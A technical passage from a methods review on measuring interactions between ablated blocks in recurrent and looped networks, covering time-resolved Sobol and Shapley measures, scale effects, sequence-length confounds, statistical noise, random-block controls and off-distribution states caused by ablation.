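φ_A(t) = L_A(t) - I(t)/2

In the linear two-unit network at t = 10, the whole-run single loss is 0.849 and I is 0.500, so the Shapley value is 0.849 − 0.500/2 = 0.599. An analyst with both values at every step can therefore recover the curve I(t). With more blocks, a gap between the two values still shows that A interacts with something, but doesn't identify which block.

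Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about interaction. Because the lesions lasted for the whole run, a unit's contribution at step t includes its influence on other units at all earlier steps. The time series therefore shows when a unit's presence affects the output, but not when the unit performed the relevant computation. Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the damaged network stable. Retraining lets intact units compensate for lesioned ones, so the values reflect what the remaining units can support as well as how the original readout used them.

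Two later papers from the group extend the method, but both assign contributions to single units or regions rather than pairs. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* measures the time-varying influence of each region on every other region in a simulated brain, using about 7 billion combinations of lesions. Regions influenced others to which they had no direct connection, as counting indirect paths would predict. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* gives each unit a contribution with the same dimensions as the output, but it was tested on a digit classifier, a language model and an image generator, none of them recurrent. Obtaining I(t) for pairs would require the merged-pair recursion at every readout step.

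### The changing yardstick

An analyst who prefers variance shares to raw values of I can calculate a pointwise Sobol index, which is a separate index for each readout step. The total variance in the denominator also changes with time, so a small share of a large variance at one step is hard to compare with a large share of a small variance at another. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017) call this the yardstick problem in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*.

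Their example is an oscillator whose swings die away, such as a weight on a spring with friction. Its position is

y(t) = ℓ e^(-αt) (cos βt + (α/β) sin βt)

where ℓ is the starting position, α is the damping and β sets the frequency. They let α vary uniformly between 3/8 and 5/8, β between 10/4 and 15/4, and ℓ between -5/4 and -3/4. The pointwise indices changed their ranking several times, and the index of α appeared to grow over time. Alexanderian and colleagues describe this growth as largely an artefact of the method.

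At t = 1, the factor e^(-αt) is 0.69 for the weakest damping and 0.54 for the strongest, a ratio of 1.3. At t = 10, the values are 0.024 and 0.002, a ratio of 12. The relative difference grows as the motion dies out, but the absolute difference is only 0.02 at t = 10, compared with 0.15 at t = 1.

Their remedy is to integrate the variances over time before dividing. For a variable or group of variables U, the time-integrated index is

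S_U(T) = ∫ D_U(t) dt / ∫ D(t) dt, with both integrals running from 0 to T

where D_U(t) is the variance that U explains at time t and D(t) is the total variance. This is an average of the pointwise indices in which each moment counts in proportion to its variance. For the oscillator, the integrated indices settled quickly as the interval grew.

The method concerns uncertain model parameters, but it applies equally to masks on blocks. In a recurrent network the integrals become sums over steps, and D_U(t) becomes the variance of the interaction component. For the linear two-unit network with whole-run masks and q = 1/2, the results are

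| t | I(t) | Pointwise index of the interaction | Index summed from step 0 to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.078 |

From step 10 to step 100, the interaction term shrinks almost to zero, but its pointwise share quadruples. By step 50, the total variance has fallen to less than 1% of its initial value. The summed index hardly changes after that, because the later steps add almost nothing to either sum.

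Summing over the whole run can obscure something important that the network does for only a few steps. Randall, Randolph and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Global sensitivity analysis informed model reduction and selection*, where they modelled how heart rate responds when a person breathes out forcefully against a closed airway. The manoeuvre lasts about 15 seconds, and integrating from the start diluted its effects, so they used a moving window that covered only the preceding 15 seconds. The integrated index rated seven parameters as unimportant throughout, but the moving window rated only five that way, because the other two became influential during the manoeuvre.

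A moving window does not help when the output fades steadily, because the variance inside the window fades too. In the two-unit network, a window over steps 41 to 50 gives the interaction a share of 0.29, almost the same as the pointwise index at step 50. Plotting I(t) in its original units next to the joint loss avoids having to choose between the window and the pointwise index, and lets readers see whether a growing ratio reflects a stronger interaction or a weaker output.

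### Effects that are curves

The pointwise and integrated indices are two ways to summarize an effect that varies with time. The Hilbert-valued framework of Langbein and colleagues covers both, along with many others. A Hilbert space is a space in which lengths and angles are defined, and its elements can be whole curves. The framework applies functional ANOVA to a model whose output is a curve, so each main effect and each interaction is also a curve. With masks as the variables, the interaction effect of two blocks is

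I(t) (m_A - q)(m_B - q)

which is the formula for a single output with I replaced by I(t).

The analyst then chooses a kernel K(t, u), a table of weights that determines how much the effect at step u counts towards the explanation at step t. There are three levels of detail:

- A time-specific effect is the weighted sum of the effects at all steps u, for one chosen t.
- A time-resolved effect is the curve of these values over all t.
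- A time-aggregated effect is their sum over all t.

If the kernel gives weight only to u = t, the time-resolved effect is I(t). A kernel that also weights neighbouring steps smooths the curve, which is useful when an event affects the output for several steps. Langbein and colleagues illustrate this with a patient in intensive care whose predicted blood values respond to an early shock and a late deterioration, each of which has an effect beyond the hour in which it occurs.

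The choice of kernel can change which interaction looks largest. Suppose one pair of blocks has an I of 1 for five steps and 0 for the next five, while another has 0.4 at all ten steps. With equal weights the totals are 5 and 4, so the first pair leads. If the last five steps count three times as much as the others, the totals are 5 and 8, and the order reverses. Langbein and colleagues prove that the order cannot reverse if one pair's I is at least as high as the other's at every step, provided no weight is negative and the effects are measured in the model's output. There is no such guarantee for variances and prediction errors.

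Aggregating I over time steps can also hide an interaction completely if I changes sign. In the two-unit network whose output has a ceiling, I is -0.48 at step 5 and +0.19 at step 13, so these values would partly cancel in a sum over steps. Squaring before summing, as in the time-integrated Sobol index, prevents this cancellation but discards the sign.

The framework also includes Sobol indices that account for covariances between steps. With a constant kernel, the aggregated index equals the Sobol index of the output summed over all steps. For steps 0 to 50 of the linear two-unit network, this gives the interaction a share of 0.097, compared with 0.076 from summing only the variances. The shares differ because the interaction is strongly correlated between neighbouring steps, so summing the output reinforces it. Neither value is more correct, but a report of such an index needs to state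 the kernel as well as q.

Langbein and colleagues tested the framework on input features, including in forecasts of market volatility and energy demand. Nobody appears to have applied it to ablation masks on recurrent blocks. The decomposition should work there too, because it requires only a value for every subset of variables, and four whole-run ablations provide those values for two blocks.

### Interactions created by a change of scale

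Effects that are additive on logits can interact after conversion to probabilities. Over time, this conversion can make an interaction appear, grow or change sign even though the effects on logits remain additive. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for models that predict the time until an event such as death.

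Such models often work with the hazard, the risk of the event at time t for someone who has not yet experienced it. In the standard Cox model, each feature adds a constant amount to the logarithm of the hazard, so on that scale there are no interactions and no effects that change with time. The probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = exp(-∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t

where h is the hazard. The paper proves that functional ANOVA finds interactions in both the hazard and the survival probability, even though the log-hazard has none. It also proves that if a single group of features has a time-dependent effect on the log-hazard, the conversion can make the effects of smaller and larger groups appear time-dependent as well.

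A small case illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose that the hazard is 0.1 and that each of two risk factors doubles it, so it is 0.2 with one factor and 0.4 with both. Treating a factor that is present as an intact block gives

| t | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | I on the survival scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.670 | -0.06 |
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 | +0.01 |
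| 10 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | +0.12 |

The interaction term I is zero at every t on the log-hazard scale. On the hazard scale it is constant at 0.4 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.1 = +0.1. It varies with t only on the survival scale, where it changes sign near t = 5.

This result matters for recurrent networks because some performance measures are survival probabilities. One example is the probability that a network has made no mistake up to step t, where a mistake is the event. Two blocks that each lower the logarithm of the error rate by a constant amount will therefore seem to interact on this measure, and the apparent interaction will change over the sequence.

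Ordinary probabilities can behave similarly when a network gathers evidence over time. Suppose two blocks each add 0.5 per step to the logit of the correct answer, independently of each other. I is zero at every step in logits, but in probabilities it is -0.01 at step 1, -0.28 at step 4 and -0.49 at step 10. The blocks seem to become backups for each other only because either one alone eventually supplies enough evidence to make the network nearly certain. Calculating I(t) in logits as well as in probabilities would reveal this.

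### Specialization in two communicating modules

Béna and Goodman provide some of the most detailed evidence on how the roles of two recurrent blocks change from step to step. In their 2025 experiments, each block, which they call a module, receives an image of a handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module can identify its own digit alone, and in principle it needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even. The networks ran for two to five steps.

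They measured specialization in three ways, each time after freezing the trained network:

- Probing: they trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from the state of one module.
- Ablation: they trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules, masked one module and recorded the loss for each digit.
- Correlation: they tested how similar a module's states were across pairs of inputs that shared one digit but differed in the other.

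Each measure starts with a score M for one module and one digit. Rescaling it as (M - b)/(1 - b) maps the baseline b to 0 and a perfect score to 1. For probing and ablation, the baseline is chance accuracy, 0.1. A module's specialization is its rescaled score for digit 0 minus its rescaled score for digit 1. If a probe on module 0 identifies digit 0 with 91% accuracy and digit 1 with 28%, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the specialization is 0.7. The network's overall value is half the absolute difference between its two modules' specializations, so it reaches 1 if each module specializes fully in a different digit.

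The three measures gave similar results when Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the modules. To follow specialization over time, they used networks with a separate input for each module and a common readout, and varied the steps at which the modules could communicate. With many connections, specialization collapsed as soon as communication began, then stayed at the lower level.

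They suspected that specialization stopped falling after the initial drop because the images did not change, so one exchange between modules provided everything useful. To test this, they added fresh noise to the images at every step, so that further exchanges would also be useful. Specialization in densely connected modules then kept falling after the initial drop, especially when the noise was strong.

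In a third experiment, each digit emerged from noise at a random step, and the modules could communicate throughout. Before either digit appeared, neither module was specialized. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it, though only one received it as input. Once both digits were visible, each module specialized in its own digit, and then specialization declined. These changes were faster with 100 connections than with one or ten. A trained module's role can therefore change from step to step, depending on what information has reached it.

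Béna and Goodman measured specialization, not I. Their ablation measure uses single losses and compares them between digits, whereas I compares a joint loss with single losses on the same digit. The two can vary independently. Suppose that a readout identifies digit 0 with 90% accuracy when both modules are intact, and that digit 1 follows the same pattern with the modules exchanged:

| Information about digit 0 | Without module 0 | Without module 1 | Without both | Specialization | I |
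|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in module 0 | 10% | 90% | 10% | high | 0 |
| A full copy in each module | 90% | 90% | 10% | none | -80 points |
| Usable only with both modules | 10% | 10% | 10% | none | +80 points |

When specialization collapses, I could thus fall, if the modules send each other copies, or rise, if they come to share one code that neither can use alone. Probing could separate these cases, because a classifier trained on one module would succeed with a full copy and fail with half of a shared code. But a probe is applied while the rest of the network is still running, so it can show what information the module contains but not what the network would do without the other module. Measuring I(t) in these networks would require masking each module alone and both together at every step at which Béna and Goodman measured specialization.

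## How the interaction term changes with sequence length

The curve I(t) shows the interaction term at each step of a single run. To test whether two blocks interact more on longer sequences, an analyst has to compare runs of different lengths T. Most recurrent networks process their inputs in order, without any input indicating how many remain. If a short sequence is identical to the beginning of a long one, such a network passes through the same states in both, so I at the last step of the short run equals I at the same step of the long run. Any further effect of length comes from what the sequences contain, where the analyst reads the output and how the analyst combines the scores.

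The exception is a network that receives its sequence length as an input. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes such a case in Mamba, a recurrent model with a variable step size that controls how quickly its state changes. The step sizes were nearly the same for sequences of every length. When the researchers added a token encoding the length to the start of each sequence, the step sizes differed between lengths and the model performed better across the training range. In such a network, two blocks could divide the computation differently on long and short sequences from the start of the sequence.

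### One network, three input patterns

In the linear two-unit network with cross-weights of 0.05, both units started at 1 and received nothing afterwards. Now suppose that they start at 0 and each receives an input of 1 at every step. Because the network is linear, the effects of the inputs add up. An input that arrives k steps before the end contributes 2(0.95^k - 0.9^k) to the interaction term, where k is 0 for the last input and T-1 for the first. Therefore

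I(T) = sum of 2(0.95^k - 0.9^k) over k from 0 to T-1 = 20 - 40 × 0.95^T + 20 × 0.9^T

The table compares this with two cases in which each unit receives only one input.

| T | Input at every step | Input at the first step only | Input nine steps before the end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 17.0 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| limit | 20 | 0 | 0.49 |

The weights are the same in all three columns. With one input at the first step, I rises and then fades, as before. With an input at every step, new signals replace those that fade, so I rises and levels off. If the only input always arrives nine steps before the end, I does not depend on T.

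The ratio I / L_AB also depends on the input pattern. At T = 50 it is 0.93 with one input at the first step and 0.46 with an input at every step. As T grows, the ratio approaches 1 in the first case but 1/2 in the second, because the latest inputs have had little time to cross between the units. A curve that rises or falls with sequence length therefore does not measure how strongly the blocks are connected.

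### What else changes with length

A longer sequence gives the blocks more steps to exchange signals. It may also place the relevant input further from the readout, contain more inputs, and exceed the lengths the network was trained on.

The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate distance. They ablated unit 776, which carries the information that a subject is plural, and tested sentences with different words between the subject and the verb:

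| Words in between | Number of words | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | under 10% |
| "most probably" | 2 | under 10% |
| "near Pat" | 2 | 29.0 points |
| "openly and deliberately" | 3 | 20.1 points |
| "near the cars" | 3 | 20.7 points |
| "near the car" | 3 | 44.0 points |
| "near the car kindly" | 4 | 35.5 points |

At a distance of three words, the loss more than doubles if the noun in between is singular, and adding a fourth word reduces it. Lakretz and colleagues found other units that track whether the latest noun is singular or plural. These units can replace unit 776 when no other noun intervenes, but they support the wrong verb form after "near the car". The interaction between unit 776 and these units should therefore be strongly negative in sentences with no intervening noun and weaker in sentences where the intervening noun misleads them. This is a prediction, because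 the researchers did not ablate unit 776 and these units together.

The content of the added inputs can matter more than their number. Liu (2026) tested this in transformers in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With neutral filler, one model recalled the code in at least 96% of cases at every length. With filler made of similar statements about randomly chosen nouns, its accuracy was 11% to 21% on contexts of 8,000 tokens or more. Some of these statements gave the river a different code, and the average number of such contradictions rose from 0.8 in contexts of 512 tokens to 50.5 in the longest ones. Someone who varied only the length would therefore have mistaken the effect of contradictions for that of length.

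Recurrent networks can also fail on sequences longer than those they trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, examined a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The standard deviation of its state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. They propose that such models fail because long sequences produce states that never occurred in training. In support of this, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could handle sequences of 128,000 after 500 further training steps that started from the final states of other sequences.

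If the interaction term I changes beyond the training length, the cause may be hidden states the network did not encounter in training rather than a change in how the blocks interact. The four runs may also reach such states at different sequence lengths, because ablation can make the states drift.

### Averages, final steps and chance accuracy

The choice of score can change how I varies with sequence length, even when the network and its inputs stay the same. For the two-unit network with one input at the first step, an analyst could calculate I from the output at the final step or average it over all steps. To obtain an accuracy, the analyst could treat four times the final output as the logit of the correct answer in a two-way choice, and have the network pick each answer with the corresponding probability.

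| T | I at the final step | I averaged over all steps | I in accuracy at the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | -46 points |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.30 | -16 points |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.40 | +19 points |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.34 | +15 points |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 | +1 point |

The average peaks later than the final value and falls more slowly, because it still includes the early steps at which the interaction was strong. It can also make the opposite error and fall when the interaction has not changed. If two blocks interact only at the last step, with an I of 1, the average is 0.1 for T = 10 and 0.01 for T = 100.

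Measured by accuracy, the units look like backups for each other on the shortest sequences, where the network is right 98% of the time with either one alone. At T = 50, the intact network is right 66% of the time, but with only one unit it is almost at chance, so nearly all the accuracy lost by ablating both units depends on having both. At T = 100, the intact network is right 51% of the time. I is close to zero there because the network has almost no accuracy above chance to lose, not because the units have become independent.

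Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, provide an example of the effect of averaging. They studied the same LSTM as Lakretz and colleagues and ablated two small groups of units that retain context for a long time. They compared the resulting drop in the probability of the correct word with the drop from ablating equally many random units:

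| Ablated group | Average over all words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nine "controller" units | larger drop than random | smaller drop than random |
| Ten "integrator" units | smaller drop than random | larger drop than random |

Both comparisons reverse between the two scores. Chien and colleagues did not ablate the two groups together, so the interaction term can't be calculated from their data. But the losses from ablating each group alone, which are needed to calculate it, depend on the position of the word.

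Large differences between ablations may not show up in accuracy once it falls to chance. Borobia and colleagues removed either the 18 layers that carry a recurrent state or the six attention layers from the hybrid language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.9% to about chance in both cases (25.0% and 21.4%). Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, rose by a factor of about 35,200 without the recurrent layers and 82 without the attention layers. They did not vary the sequence length, but accuracy would have the same limitation if long sequences pushed it to chance.

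Accuracy can fall below chance after joint ablation. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, ranked the units of 20 Italian LSTMs by the loss from ablating each one alone, then ablated the highest-ranked units together. In sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, average accuracy reached chance after two units were ablated and then fell below it, because the damaged networks were biased toward singular verbs. A joint loss can therefore keep growing after the network has lost the relevant information, and the bias behind this growth may itself vary with sequence length.

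### Separating the causes

An analyst can vary one aspect of length while holding the others as constant as possible:

| Change | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add neutral steps before the relevant input | T | distance to the readout, number of relevant inputs |
| Move the relevant input within the sequence | distance to the readout | T, number of relevant inputs |
| Replace neutral steps with relevant inputs | number of relevant inputs | T, distance of the earliest relevant input |
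| Connect the blocks for only part of the run | steps available for exchange | T, distance, number of relevant inputs |

All four runs for I use the same sequences, and every length lies inside the training range. The first change corresponds to the last column of the table of input patterns, where I stays at 0.49. If I changes under this test in a trained network, the cause can't be distance or the number of relevant inputs.

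The last change is necessary because moving the relevant input also changes how many steps the blocks have to exchange its signal. Suppose the two units receive one input at the first step and the connections between them work for only the next nine updates. I / L_AB is then 0.39 at T = 10 and stays at 0.39 for every longer run, although I itself shrinks. With permanent connections, the ratio would approach 1 as T grows. In a trained network, however, cutting the connections is a further intervention that may itself cause damage.

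Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg set out similar rules for testing language models in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). The relevant passages must be identical at every length, the added text must not contradict them, and the experimenter must control where they appear. Their questions required combining two facts, which they placed at the start, in the middle, at the end or at random positions in texts of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. Padding the texts only with copies of the relevant paragraphs also lowered the accuracy of the transformers they tested, so padding can affect accuracy even when it contains nothing irrelevant.

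Hiding the filler is a poor substitute for using neutral filler. In one of Liu's transformers, masking 32,000 tokens of filler from attention while keeping the original positions lowered accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps between positions, which do not occur in training. In a simple recurrent network, the equivalent would be to skip the update at each filler token. Filler would then leave the state unchanged, so the long run would reproduce the short one.

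Scores at different sequence lengths should also cover matching positions. If the analyst averages over the last ten steps at T = 20, the average at T = 100 should also cover the last ten steps. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu calculate perplexity separately for each position, which avoids mixing early and late steps. For computing I, the average log-probability at each position is preferable to perplexity, because perplexity's exponential scale can produce an interaction from effects that are additive in log-probability.

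Comparing a network trained on short sequences with one trained on long sequences is a different experiment from testing a single network at several lengths. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* reports that Mamba appears to adapt its strategy to the sequence lengths used in training, so a difference in the interaction term I between two such networks could reflect different solutions to the task.

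### Evidence from recurrent language models

No study of LSTMs, Mamba or RWKV (another recurrent language model) appears to have measured the losses from single and joint ablations at several sequence lengths. The claim that the interaction term I depends on length therefore rests on indirect evidence and on derivations such as those for the two-unit network.

The closest experiment is by Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave Mamba models lists of up to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked them to complete one of them. To find channels with a long memory, they multiplied each channel's forget factors over the whole list and selected channels in which most of the products stayed high. They then took the three layers with the most such channels and set those channels' forget factors to zero at the first statement.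 Recall of that statement fell sharply, while ablating the same number of random channels had little effect.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, ablation reduced accuracy more as the list got longer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the reduction was smaller for 32 statements than for shorter lists. Airlangga and colleagues suggest that this model recalled the first statement poorly even without ablation, so there was less accuracy to lose.

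Both results are joint losses for a whole group of channels. Without single losses for parts of the group, they do not show whether the interaction term grows, shrinks or stays the same as lists get longer. The same threshold may also select different channels at different lengths, because a product of forget factors is usually smaller over a longer list. To measure I across lengths, an analyst would need to select the channels once, divide them into two blocks and use the same blocks for every list.

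### Repetition over depth instead of time

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once with the same weights. This recurrence is over depth, so the number of repetitions for each token does not grow with the sequence. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured single and joint ablation effects in Accordion, a looped transformer with 24 layers. At its highest setting, Accordion runs each of layers 7 to 18 twice in a row.

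The researchers removed what the second pass contributed at one layer at a time, then at three layers together. They recorded the increase in prediction error in thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is the unit of error with natural logarithms).

| Layers | Sum of single costs | Joint cost | Joint cost / sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
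| 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 | 103% |
| 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

Removing the second passes of three adjacent layers together had 15% to 33% of the summed effect of removing each one alone, compared with 96% to 103% for spaced layers. The adjacent and spaced groups cover the same twelve layers, so the individual effects add up to 53.30 in both cases. The joint effects add up to 13.16 for the adjacent groups and 53.62 for the spaced ones.

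Ablating two adjacent layers does not always produce a subadditive effect. The effect of ablating layers 10 and 11 together was 47% of the sum of their separate effects, but for layers 9 and 10 it was 97%. Zhang and colleagues caution that each group contains a different combination of layers, so the results do not isolate the effect of spacing.

Part of the subadditivity may arise because the model never trained with just one second pass removed. In training, it repeated none of the twelve layers, the first three, six or nine, or all twelve. Removing the second passes of layers 16, 17 and 18 together restores one of these patterns, but removing any one of them alone does not. Some of the harm from single removals may come from this mismatch with training, much as a recurrent network can fail on sequences longer than those it trained on.

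Zhang and colleagues examined input length only for the removal of all second passes together. This harmed performance 1.44 times as much on longer inputs (mostly several hundred to 4,096 tokens) as on inputs of up to 256 tokens. They did not report how the effect of removing each second pass alone varies with length, so it is unknown whether the interaction between the repeated layers also grows on longer inputs.

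## Noise, replacement values and the choice of blocks

The interaction term I combines four measurements, so it contains the random error of all four and is harder to measure than a single loss.

### Random error in the four runs

Suppose each measured value has an independent error with standard deviation σ. When values are added or subtracted, the variances of their errors add. A single loss is the difference between two values, so its variance is 2σ² and its standard error is 1.41σ. The interaction I combines four values, so its variance is 4σ² and its standard error is 2σ. Measuring I with the same standard error as a single loss therefore takes twice as many test inputs. If I is a tenth as large as the loss, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 200 times as many.

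In the earlier example, where the four runs had accuracies of 90%, 70%, 80% and 68%, I is +8 points. If the analyst measures each accuracy on a different set of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of I is 2.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about +3 to +13 points.

Using the same inputs in all four runs usually reduces the standard error of I. An input that is hard for every version of the network lowers all four values by a similar amount, and this shift mostly cancels because I adds two of the values and subtracts the other two. Suppose the logits in each run have a standard deviation of 2 across inputs, while I, calculated separately for each input, has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 inputs per run, the standard error of I is 0.2 if each run has its own inputs and 0.025 if all four runs share them. Reaching 0.025 without sharing would take 64 times as many inputs per run.

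If the hidden state receives noise at every step, all four runs should also receive the same noise. The analyst can instead switch the noise off, as Saha and colleagues did when they evaluated recurrent networks they had trained with noise. When the replacement value is random, Gong and colleagues draw it once for each component and reuse it in every run they compare. Using the same random values helps less if a recurrent network amplifies small differences, because after many steps the four runs may respond differently to the same noise.

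A bootstrap interval takes the pairing into account. The analyst calculates I for each of n inputs, then draws n of these values at random with replacement and averages them, repeating the draw and the averaging several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) recommend routine resampling of this kind for transformers. They found that the effect of a single component varied widely between inputs of the same type. With enough paired inputs, even tiny interactions become detectable, so an interval that excludes zero does not mean that the interaction is large enough to matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts and could distinguish an interaction of 0.004 between two attention heads from zero.

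Resampling the inputs does not cover every source of variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts with different wording tend to activate different circuits in a language model, so a bootstrap interval from sentences of one form may not hold for another. To learn whether a second network trained on the same task would have a similar I, the analyst has to train several networks from different random starting weights and treat each network's I as one observation. The analyst must also select blocks by the same rule in every network, because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another.

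### Testing many pairs

Ten blocks form 45 pairs. If no pair interacts, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about two on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.26 standard errors for 45 pairs, and to 4.11 for the 1,275 pairs of connections in the Space Invaders network, where the researchers used a cut-off of two standard deviations. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the reported pairs.

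All 45 interaction terms include the value for the intact network, so if chance raises that value by one point, every term rises by one point. An analyst could mistake this shared shift for a general dependence among the blocks. Measuring the intact network more precisely than the ablated ones reduces the risk.

The largest of many interaction estimates tends to be too large, because a pair of blocks is more likely to rank first when noise raises its estimate. Measuring the selected pair again on new inputs removes this bias.

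### Random blocks as controls

In a recurrent network, comparing I with zero is often the wrong test. Suppose that four linear units each have a weight of 0.9 to themselves and 0.02 to every other unit, that all start at 1, and that the output is their sum. Every way of splitting them into two pairs gives an I of 0.92 at step 10, out of a joint loss of 2.66. The interaction is real, but it comes from the wiring of the whole network and is not specific to the chosen blocks. To check for this, the analyst can draw many random pairs of non-overlapping blocks with the same sizes as A and B, calculate I for each pair, and see where the original I falls among these values.

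Gong and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in the name-choosing circuit of GPT-2 small, which is a transformer. They recorded how far each ablation lowered the model's margin in favour of the correct name:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

They found that ablating a random set of the same size was roughly additive, so the number of ablated heads alone does not explain why the joint loss is almost twice the sum of the individual losses. If each group counts as one block, I is 0.28 + 0.30 - 1.30 = -0.72. If each of the eleven heads counts as a block, I is 0.67 - 1.30 = -0.63, because it includes positive interactions within the groups that add up to 0.09.

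Matching random control sets to the chosen blocks only in size is inadequate, because ablating random heads may do little damage, and blocks that hardly affect the output have little opportunity to interact. In a related test, Gong and colleagues found that ablating three random heads raised the margin by 0.15, whereas ablating the three main heads lowered it by 0.28. They therefore searched 5,000 random triples for the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage, overall change to the output and depth.

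After three heads were ablated, the remaining heads were ranked by how much their effects had grown. When the ablated heads were the main heads, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time. For the matched triples, the figure was about 40%, somewhat below the 50% expected by chance. How much the backups' effects grow therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. In a recurrent network, an analyst could likewise match random blocks to A and B by the loss from ablating each block alone.

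### States outside the normal range

An ablation can also put a network into states that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Suppose the normal states of two units fill a disc of radius r, with one state at the right edge and another at the top. Combining the first unit's value from the right-edge state with the second unit's value from the top state gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc, although each value is normal on its own. The paper proves that some such combination falls outside the normal region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the units' axes.

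A recurrent network feeds the altered state back at every step, so the departure can grow. Suppose that blocks A and B each send a constant signal of 1 to a unit u in the residual and inhibit it:

u(t) = max(0, 1.2 u(t-1) + 0.1 - 0.1(a + b))

Here a and b are the signals from A and B, u starts at 0, and any activity in u lowers the output by the same amount. With one or both blocks intact, u stays silent. If the analyst sets both blocks to zero, u receives 0.1 at every step and amplifies its own activity:

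| Step | Each single loss | Joint loss | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | -0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.74 | -0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.60 | -2.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 18.67 | -18.67 |

Either block can keep u silent, so the blocks look like strong backups for each other. But neither block's signal varies with the input, so this I is not evidence about how the blocks process the input. Grant and colleagues call a route like u a hidden pathway, one that is inactive in normal operation but affects behaviour under an intervention. In a tanh network, u's activity would eventually stop growing, but it could still reach a level that never occurs in the intact network.

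### Limiting and detecting drift

One remedy is to replace a block's activity at each time step with its average over inputs at that step. In the example, both signals then stay at 1, u stays silent and I is zero. A single average over the whole run is less suitable when activity changes with time. A block that normally rises from 0.1 to 0.9 would be fixed at 0.5, which is too high at the start and too low at the end.

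Averaging by time step works only if each step falls at the same point in the task for every input. In the multitask networks of Saha and colleagues, the length of each task period varies between trials, so at the same step one trial may still be showing a stimulus while another has reached the delay. Averaging within matching periods reduces this problem. Even then, the average may be a state that no input produces, or it may conflict with the activity of the intact blocks on a particular input.

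Ablating the blocks for a short window gives the state less time to drift. In the example, an ablation of up to three steps leaves u below 0.5, and u decays back toward zero once A and B are restored. After four steps, u has reached 0.54 and keeps growing even with both blocks back. The longest safe window depends on the network, and the analyst has to find it by following the state after the ablation ends. A short window can also miss a contribution, such as maintaining a memory over a long delay, if the rest of the network can compensate during the window.

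Another check is to vary the strength of the ablation. Gong and colleagues reduced the output of the main heads by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 with the main heads intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This steady growth suggests that the interaction does not depend on an abrupt change at full ablation. In a recurrent network, reducing a block's state by 25% at every step would compound. If the block sustains its activity through its own linear loop, only 6% of the original signal would remain after ten steps. Scaling only the signals that the block sends to other units avoids compounding inside the block.

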